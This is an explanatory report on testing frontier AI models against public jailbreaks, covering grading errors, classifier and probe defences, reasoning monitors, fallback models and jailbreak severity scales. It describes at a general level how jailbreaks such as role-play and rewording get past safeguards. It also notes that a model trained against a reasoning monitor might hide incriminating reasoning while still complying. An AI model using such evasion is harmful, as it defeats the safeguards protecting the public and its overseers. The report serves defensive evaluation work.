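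The last filter is much harsher, since it requires 54 successes out of 72. With perfect grading, an attack that truly works 90% of the time would almost always pass. Because the grading misses some successes, the attack's measured success rate is about 69%, and it would pass only about 15% of the time. For attacks of this strength, the bound from 1,000 clean combinations rises from 0.3% to about 2%.

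This calculation is rough because it assumes that the grader misses the same share of successes for every attack and every model. No miss rate has been measured for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and the 23.6% comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The 600 answers that people labelled included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but the final labels showed no real jailbreaks among those 200, so the grader had none to miss. Those 200 answers are also a small clean result that doesn't rely on the automated grader. They put the success rate of the sample's attacks below about 3% for each of the two models.

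Human labels can be wrong too. The team had people relabel the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This changed 18 of the human labels, including those on all five supposed jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. The team didn't recheck the answers on which the grader and the human agreed, so any mistakes the two shared are still in the data.

FAR.AI had a good reason for its strict filters. The first round produced 60,000 graded answers per model, so at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, even a perfectly secure model would have appeared to fail about 1,400 times. Requiring four successes out of eight removes nearly all of these false alarms. The chance that even one combination would pass the filter through grading error alone, in any domain, is only about 13%. But the strict filters also make FAR.AI's clean results less trustworthy than its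 reported jailbreaks. Automated judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tended to make the opposite error, flagging safe answers as unsafe. A clean result from such a judge would be more convincing, but even a safe system would rarely get one.

A developer can reduce the problem with little effort by having people read some of the answers that the grader marked as harmless, starting with those from the attacks that came closest to succeeding. A system card that reports no jailbreaks would be more useful if it also gave the number of near misses.

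### Two results for Claude Fable 5

Two results for Fable 5 seem to conflict. None of the 30 public jailbreaks that Anthropic's outside partner tried before launch worked, but at least 11 from 0DIN's catalogue worked on launch day. The partner tested the launch version of the cyber safeguards, so a last-minute change to those safeguards can't explain the difference. There are four other possible explanations.

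The partner and 0DIN may have tested for different kinds of harm. The partner's requests were all about cyberattacks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* lists five standard tests for a jailbreak: getting a model to explain how to make methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent or weaponised anthrax, or to reproduce the opening of a Harry Potter novel word for word. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) adds genetic manipulation to the subjects 0DIN scores. None of these concerns cyberattacks. Hall, who reported the 11 successes, doesn't say whether 0DIN used these tests for its launch-day run.

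If it did, some of the successes could be jailbreaks that Anthropic never built a classifier to stop. At launch, Anthropic said its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). A jailbreak that gets the model to recite a novel falls outside all of these areas, so it might only have to get past the model's training. It also wouldn't count as a jailbreak under the strict definition that Anthropic's spokesperson gave SecurityWeek that week, which required meaningful help with high-risk activities.

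The partner's 30 jailbreaks are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many are also in 0DIN's catalogue. If the catalogue is large, chance alone could explain the difference between the partner's results and 0DIN's. It has at least 130 entries, because that many worked on Opus 4.7. If it had exactly 130 and 11 of them worked on Fable 5, 30 chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time. With 500 entries, they would all fail about half the time.

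0DIN's standard tests measure how much of the expected content an answer contains. An answer has to score 70% to qualify for a bounty, or 80% on the copyright test. Anthropic says the model "complied" with none of the partner's requests, but doesn't say what the partner counted as compliance. The same partial answer might count as a successful jailbreak in one test but not in the other.

Some of the 11 successes may have been against Opus 4.8, the fallback model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering. But 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8, so if 0DIN had run most of its catalogue and routinely counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, its total should have been much closer to 91.

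The partner probably left out Opus 4.8's replies to blocked requests when it scored Fable 5. It found Fable 5 more robust than Opus 4.8, which suggests that Opus 4.8 complied with some of the same requests. If the partner had counted Opus 4.8's replies as Fable 5's, it would probably not have reported zero.

The published accounts establish only that the partner tested cyber requests and no others. The difference in harms seems the most likely explanation. 0DIN could answer most of the remaining questions without revealing any prompts by stating which test each of the 11 jailbreaks passed and which model gave the answer.

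### Why a fixed list gives only a minimum

A jailbreak that works in a static test proves that the model has that weakness, barring grading errors. If every jailbreak fails, the model may still have weaknesses that the test didn't cover, so the results give only a minimum for how vulnerable it is. FAR.AI based its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this asymmetry. A developer that fails the standard has left out defences that competitors already use, but passing doesn't guarantee that its model is secure.

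A test can look varied and still be static. FAR.AI counts an attack as static if an AI rewrites the prompt without seeing how the target responds, or if the attacker sends a follow-up message written in advance. An attack is adaptive only if the attacker uses the target's responses to decide what to try next. Adaptive attackers generally succeed more often than those who work through a fixed list.

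The difference between static and adaptive attacks probably matters most for the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stall against such models, while adaptive ones can be particularly effective. They left adaptive attacks out because each needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of prompts but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. Without adaptive attacks, their test is least informative about the two models that passed it.

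A publicly known jailbreak can also be a search method, and rerunning every published prompt would not show how a model holds up against it. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, spent about five days applying an automated search method that researchers had already published. The firm found no universal jailbreak, but it got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on agent tasks.

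For this reason, Anthropic states its expectation for the cyber classifiers in terms of time. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfectly robust. The UK AI Security Institute had partial success within hours, which may contradict this, depending on which kind of jailbreak Anthropic meant. But an adaptive test could at least prove the claim wrong, while failed public prompts could not, however many were tried.

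### Published tests and secret ones

A clean result means little if the developer trained its safeguards on the test's own prompts. This is called overfitting, and it can happen by accident when published prompts end up in training data. 0DIN's standard tests are also vulnerable to overfitting because 0DIN publishes the subjects, the pass marks and the scoring software. A developer could lower its count of working jailbreaks by blocking those few subjects thoroughly, even if the same techniques still worked on all other subjects. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but outsiders couldn't easily rule it out.

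MLCommons keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark secret to reduce overfitting and to avoid spreading useful attacks. Its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split into a public practice set and a private official set. If a system does much better on the practice set than on an equally hard private set, its developer has probably overfitted the safeguards to the published prompts.

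But secrecy makes a clean result harder to check. A jailbreak can fail because the model resists it or because the tester implemented it badly, and readers who can't see the prompts can't tell which. MLCommons deals with this by keeping the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review. It also recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing would pass any jailbreak test.

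A secret test also becomes less secret each time somebody uses it. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the prompts to that company. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would use the traffic it retained to defend against new jailbreaks, but not to train new Claude models. FAR.AI went further and gave developers an unredacted version of its report before publication so they could improve their safeguards. That was responsible, but a clean result on the same 1,500 combinations would now be weaker evidence than it was in July.

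FAR.AI can easily draw new combinations of its 67 building blocks, because it has used only a tiny fraction of the 100 million available. New combinations make it harder for a model to pass the test with safeguards that only recognise particular prompts. They help less if the safeguards are fitted to the blocks themselves, so the test also needs new blocks from time to time.

### Are jailbroken answers less useful?

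Some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, as Anthropic found with PhD-level science questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) gave this loss its name. If the loss were always large, a developer could worry less about the jailbreaks its tests had missed, because attackers who found them would get poor answers.

Timm and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on the tax for safety. They cite a newer paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Daniel Zhu and colleagues, for the finding that the tax disappears as models become more capable. If so, the models with the most dangerous abilities would also lose the least capability when jailbroken.

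Most jailbreak tests can't measure the tax because they don't check whether the harmful answers are correct. FAR.AI's human labellers weren't specialists in weapons or biology. For the technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, so a detailed but wrong answer could count as a success. This could exaggerate the danger from weaker models more than from stronger ones.

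Even a small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak could matter in a long task. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If the jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 90% per step, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the attacker can spot the mistakes. Somebody writing malware can run the code, see that it fails and ask again, whereas checking a step in making a biological weapon may take laboratory work and skills that the attacker doesn't have.

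## How can a known jailbreak be closed before release, and at what cost?

If a known jailbreak works on a nearly finished model, the developer can train the model to refuse it, retrain a classifier to catch it, monitor the model's reasoning for signs of it, send suspicious requests to a weaker model, or limit access to vetted users. Some of these fixes take less than a day and others take weeks or months, and nearly all of them inconvenience users who aren't attempting a jailbreak.

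### More safety training

A developer can train the model on examples of the jailbreak, with a refusal as the correct answer to each. Timm and colleagues also recommend training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. If this worked well, no user could switch off the safety rules or redefine the model's role, so it would help against DAN and many of the jailbreaks derived from it at once.

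Fixing the model itself can be quick. When SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain dangerous biology requests, OpenAI supplied a corrected one about a week later. But any change to a model can affect its other behaviour, so the developer has to repeat tests it has already finished. Too much training on refusals can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

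*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on this fix. Retraining a large model is expensive, and safety training provides no further protection once an attacker gets past it.

### Blocking the text or the idea

The fastest fix is a filter that looks for the text of the published jailbreak. It needs few resources and rarely blocks anything harmless, but rewording the prompt defeats it. If each of ten words can be swapped for one synonym, the prompt has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, and the filter matches only one. Rewording usually doesn't weaken the attack much, because the jailbreak depends on an idea, such as a role or a disguise, rather than on particular words.

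To block the idea behind a jailbreak, a developer needs a filter trained on many versions of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* that a language model can write those versions from very few real examples. They gave their defences as few as one successful example of each of six known techniques. The model summarised how the example worked, then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique, aimed at other harmful requests.

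The best defence was a small classifier that screened requests before they reached the model. After training on the imitations and on harmless conversations, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6%, and that of variants missing from its training by 93.6%. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the imitations.

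Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that matched the jailbreaks. The patterns cut the success rate of the same techniques more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did.

The experiment was easier than real defence in that Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the repaired classifier. They also assumed that a developer would notice a successful jailbreak soon after somebody used it, and warned that quick repairs aren't enough where a single answer could do great harm. If a jailbreak is already public, the developer can collect examples before release instead of waiting for somebody to use it on the released model.

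### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers also learn from machine-written examples, but they start from written rules instead of observed attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trained the first generation:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
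2. A model without the usual refusals writes requests and answers that cover every rule.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes further attacks.
5. The company trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, and adds a large pool of harmless text so that they don't block too much.

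The classifier for answers updates its score with every token, or piece of a word, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The developer can add a new jailbreak to steps 3 and 4 and retrain, or change the constitution if a new kind of harm appears.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the rate of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The test included jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on. The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests.

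Sharma and colleagues also report that human attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a model guarded by an earlier prototype of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype had a much higher refusal rate, so this result doesn't show that the later version, with its modest drawbacks, is equally robust. Anthropic says that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

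*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer kind of classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50% more to run. It also helps against attackers who scatter a harmful request through harmless material.

To save money, the team put the cheap detector in front. It is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation that the model has already computed by a learned weight and adds up the results:

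probe score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + a constant

In an example with one of Google's open models, the probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier. The team trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't make a whole answer look harmful. If an exchange goes on to the stronger classifier, the system combines the two scores:

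final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

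| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is therefore probably more robust than the first generation, but the counts can't show that it improves on the two designs in between.

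The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But in their own measurements, Cunningham and colleagues found that a first-generation design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final design refused about a third less than that.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage design without a probe either, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the result for the final design calls for caution.

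### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another system read it. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may reveal that a model is about to comply with a harmful request, even if the answer will be encoded or translated. The user's instructions about style also don't have to apply to reasoning that the user never sees, so an attacker may find the reasoning harder to disguise.

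A developer can add a monitor of this kind to a finished model without retraining it. The monitor uses extra computation, and it can raise false alarms when a model's reasoning covers a dangerous subject before the model declines to help. Training the model until the monitor stops flagging it would probably be a mistake, since the model might learn to leave incriminating content out of its reasoning while still complying with harmful requests.

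### Hours or years?

Since 2024, other teams have tried to make learning from a few examples routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that learned ten attacks one after another and, with full training, blocked every test attempt for each of them. It starts learning when a prompt looks unusual, so it can miss harmful requests that look like ordinary text. When Ming and colleagues tried it on six new threats, it never reacted to two of them for this reason.

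Ming and colleagues' system updates a small guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. For each new threat, staff spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes about five hours to write 4,000 training examples, three hours to check and select them, and six hours to retrain the guard. Some updates need eight more hours of training. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did most of the work.

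Half the new examples are harmless, and some of these closely resemble the attack. For a role-play jailbreak, the old guard caught 97% of harmful prompts, but only because it blocked most prompts in that form, including 67% of harmless ones. The update kept the detection rate at about 98% and cut false alarms to 1.7%. A new version can normally go live only if it scores well on the new threat and doesn't get much worse on any earlier one.

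Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The threats included new kinds of harmful content as well as jailbreaks. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. It also handles only single requests and answers, so its results are not evidence about jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation.

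Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. For known techniques, the results from Sangfor and from Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A developer that has a working example and a classifier it can retrain has little excuse for leaving the jailbreak open for months.

Google has a stronger case if "fixing" means making a model hard to jailbreak in general. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports an attack that adapts after each failure and succeeded 50% of the time against an AI agent with no defence. Two existing defences that didn't adapt to the attack cut this only to 39.9% and 35.2%. Quick repairs also depend on layered defences that are slow to build, because a company without classifiers, monitoring and a way to test updates has nothing to retrain.

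### The repair of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted on the Amazon researchers' report on June 12, 2026, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information that wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

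The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the report. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a reworded version or a combination with another jailbreak, which matters because the idea was public by then.

Anthropic also said that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. These false positives are hard to avoid because the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary programming work. The conversation alone gives a classifier little evidence for telling a defender from an attacker.

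The security benefit was probably small, because weaker models could do the same work. One of them, Opus 4.8, answered instead when the new classifier blocked a request. Two months later, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, allowing much of what the repair had blocked. The repair may still have been necessary to get the model back online, but it is a poor example of a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks for users.

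### The safety margin

Fable 5 was blocking many harmless requests before the repair because Anthropic had given it a wide safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a plain request for ransomware gets 0.9. A jailbreak that disguises the request lowers its score to 0.4. The disguised request gets past a classifier that blocks scores above 0.5, but not one that blocks scores above 0.2. The lower threshold gives more protection against undiscovered jailbreaks, but it also blocks a programmer's harmless question that scores 0.3.

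If attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. If 10 requests in a million are attacks, and a classifier catches all 10 but also blocks 0.05% of the others, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, or about 98% of everything it blocks.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claburn (2026) reported customers' complaints the next day in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says that the question "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards.

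The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Anthropic's earlier system, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of individual requests. If every request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of 50-request sessions would trigger one. Fable 5's classifiers also covered more subjects. Still, the complaints suggest that harmless users noticed them far more often than the earlier system's.

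A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, which gives up some protection, or by teaching the classifier to make finer distinctions. Anthropic mainly took the second approach for biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

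Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, wrote new training data and retrained the classifier. In an update on August 7, it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model in its tests. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

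Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and ambiguous requests, but it published no before-and-after results for jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company kept when it narrowed the margin.

Later versions suggest that developers can reduce false alarms further. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards but said that they caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early tests.

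### Handing requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so a user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. This makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. A developer can set up this handover quickly if it already has a suitable model and a classifier to decide when to use it.

The arrangement protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. For biology requests, Anthropic has since switched Fable 5's fallback to Opus 5, which it says can't help a malicious user as much. A developer that upgrades the fallback model to please customers therefore has to check again that the new model is weak enough in the blocked subjects.

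Developers also have to decide whether to tell users about the switch. Anthropic originally planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers when someone seemed to be using it to develop a competing frontier model. Understanding AI reports that researchers objected, partly because they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Within about a day, the company changed the plan and said it would openly switch those users to Opus 4.8. A visible notice helps attackers, who learn at once that a classifier has caught them and can try something else. But secret changes would leave honest users with bad answers and no explanation.

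### Limiting access to vetted users

Vetting users reduces the number of people who can try a jailbreak, though it doesn't fix the jailbreak itself. It also gives legitimate users an alternative when the safeguards block their work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing security or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

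If testing uncovers a jailbreak shortly before launch, a developer could release the model to vetted organisations while it works on the fix. Something similar happened on June 26, 2026, when the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, five days before Fable 5 came back for everyone.

Requiring approval hurts people who can't get it or can't wait for it. An independent researcher or a small foreign hospital may have just as good a reason to use the model as a large American company, but find it harder to prove. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it was working on vetted access for researchers.

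## Why does it matter that a jailbreak is public?

Fixing a jailbreak takes staff time and often means blocking some harmless requests, so a developer that knows of several has to decide which to fix first. A public one usually deserves priority because many more people can use it. Publicity is also likely to affect how customers, governments and courts judge a developer that leaves the jailbreak unfixed.

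### Expected harm

Risk assessment normally has three parts, according to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025): identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences. The paper argues that tests of a model's hacking skills identify a hazard but estimate its frequency only partially. For a jailbreak, frequency and consequences can be broken down into four factors:

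expected harm = people who can obtain the method × share who would misuse it × chance that misuse succeeds × added harm per success

"Added harm" means harm beyond what the same person could have done without the jailbreak. The table applies the formula to a secret and a public version of one jailbreak over a year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People who can obtain the method | 20 | 50,000 |
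| Share who would misuse it | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that misuse succeeds | 20% | 40% |
| Added harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm over the year | $4,000 | $20 million |

Publication multiplies the expected harm by 5,000 in this example. Most of the increase comes from the number of people, which grows 2,500-fold. The chance of success also doubles, because users tell each other which wording works on which model, much as Reddit users kept rewriting DAN.

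Publication also gives the developer examples to train a classifier on. If a fix cut the chance of success to 1%, the public version's expected harm would fall sharply to $500,000 a year, which is still 125 times the figure for the unfixed secret version.

These factors are hard to estimate. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one model of an AI-assisted attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated them again. Their confidence varied greatly. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a jailbreak than for estimating the harm from either. If the share of people who would misuse the jailbreak and the added harm are the same for both versions, they don't affect the 5,000-fold difference.

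Among people who know a jailbreak, the share who would misuse it may well be higher if the jailbreak is public. The people who know a secret jailbreak are often professional testers, who are unlikely to misuse it, while a public one also reaches criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks.

Averages can also hide a few very dangerous users. In the invented example, 50 people would misuse the public jailbreak. If one of them were a professional who could do $50 million of damage instead of $1 million, the expected harm would nearly double, from $20 million to $39.6 million. But such a person might have found the jailbreak on their own, in which case publishing it added little to the danger they posed.

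### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale from July 2026, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, uses similar ingredients. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
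| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. It lowers the score if a jailbreak produces many outputs but only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. The discoverability scale also starts at 0, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for methods that testers can find with standard effort.

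The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Staff may raise the level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak that is still unfixed.

If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the process ends with a rating of CJS-0, however public the jailbreak is. Anthropic gives this rating to an example of SQL injection (an old way of attacking databases) that common tutorials already teach. In another of its examples, it gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

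The Frontier Model Forum's November draft has nearly the same four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware explains that capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The final rating is the sum of severity and likelihood.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to write exploits for several kinds of software flaw, somewhat better than existing tools can, but only when a skilled user guides it. The table shows scores for this invented case on the Forum's four components before the method is published, after somebody posts it, and after somebody else releases software that lets a novice use it. The scores of 1 and 2 are judgement calls, and the totals assume that each component counts equally.

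| Component | Secret | Method posted | Easy software released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scope | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

On Anthropic's scale, publishing a description of a jailbreak would raise its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum without changing the other scores. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization by assuming the attacker already has the method, so a description doesn't affect that score, but publishing software that carries out the jailbreak would.

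The Forum advises against relying on its draft until it has addressed the comments on it. Both drafts also cover only cyberattacks, so neither includes a grade for a jailbreak for biological weapons.

0DIN's older score does not depend on whether a jailbreak is public. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. Leaving out publicity makes sense for a bounty programme, which is meant to reward people for reporting jailbreaks before they spread, but it makes the score a poor guide to what a developer should fix first.

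### Should the scores be added or multiplied?

The expected-harm formula multiplies its factors, whereas both scales add their scores. These can amount to the same thing, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(people × share × chance × harm) = log(people) + log(share) + log(chance) + log(harm)

If each point on a scale stands for a tenfold increase, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities. In the invented example, publication made the method available to 2,500 times as many people, which adds 3.4 points, and doubled the chance of success, which adds another 0.3. The total of 3.7 is fairly close to the 3 points that publication adds on the Forum's scale.

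Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one below. It is right to treat a capability gain of 0 differently, because if the added harm is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factors are. A plain sum would miss this. A discoverability score of 0 shouldn't end the scoring, because it means only that the method is hard to obtain.

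But the levels are probably too close together to represent expected harm. If "several times" means five, then a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 (5 × 5 × 5). Publication alone made a 5,000-fold difference in the example, and each level would have to be about 17 times as serious as the last to cover that range in three steps. A method in an obscure repository also gets the same full score for discoverability as one that millions of people have seen.

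Adding scores works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis. If the Forum's component scores were simply added, a public, broad and easy jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would get 10 points. A confidential jailbreak that gave the attacker everything an unprotected model could do, across many tasks, might get 7. If each point means a tenfold increase, the first jailbreak would be rated a thousand times as serious. That order could be badly wrong if the first helped people deface websites and the second could help someone shut down a power grid, because the gap between capability scores of 1 and 3 might greatly understate how much worse the second harm would be. This may be why the Forum made capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

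Neither scale measures what share of people would misuse the jailbreak, or whether anybody is already doing so. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, its standard severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The industry has since added EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's cybersecurity agency no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS.

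A system like EPSS needs data on real attacks, and for jailbreaks most of that data is in developers' private traffic. Anthropic does consider active misuse when it responds to a jailbreak. It says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on an agent that can operate a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. The model's developer can't always know which its customers are building, so customers will have to do some of the grading themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

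### Why the same jailbreak can change level

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later. Graders therefore have to measure capability gain against the tools that exist on the day they grade.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw receives a serious grade in December 2021 but only CJS-0 today. The model does the same thing in both cases, but scanners can now find the flaw too.

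The example also shows that the danger of a jailbreak depends on what has become public. Publishing a jailbreak makes it more dangerous because more people can use it. But if the software flaw it would reveal is also public, the jailbreak is usually less dangerous, since defenders can write patches and attackers no longer need the model to find the flaw.

A public jailbreak's grade can rise as well as fall when it is used on a more capable model. Suppose a jailbreak gets an old model to write simple malware that anyone could already download. Its capability gain is zero, so it is graded CJS-0. If the same jailbreak works on a new model that can write malware no existing tool can match, it could receive the highest grade on the day that model is released. A developer therefore can't carry over an old CJS-0 grade when it releases a more capable model.

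### Easy to test and hard to excuse

Publicity matters partly for reasons that have little to do with the probability of misuse. One is that public jailbreaks are cheap to test. In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI calls the weaknesses it found preventable with existing engineering. A developer that missed a jailbreak can reasonably say it was hard to find if finding it took months of specialist work, but not if it cost roughly $58, as FAR.AI reports for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

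Developers can build such a test from existing work. The MLCommons *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark that tests models against widely known attacks and produces records for auditors.

Public jailbreaks also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the jailbreak, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, he got an automated reply, and only he and xAI could be sure that xAI had been told. When Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5, Anthropic answered publicly, although it disputed that they showed a jailbreak. The companies and the cases differ in other ways, but a claim is harder to ignore when customers and journalists are asking about it.

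Outsiders can also test a model against public jailbreaks. Hall's company, 0DIN, was running previously known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the day it came out, and Hall published the results within a week. A corporate customer can then ask why the developer hadn't run the same test, and a competitor can advertise that its own model passed.

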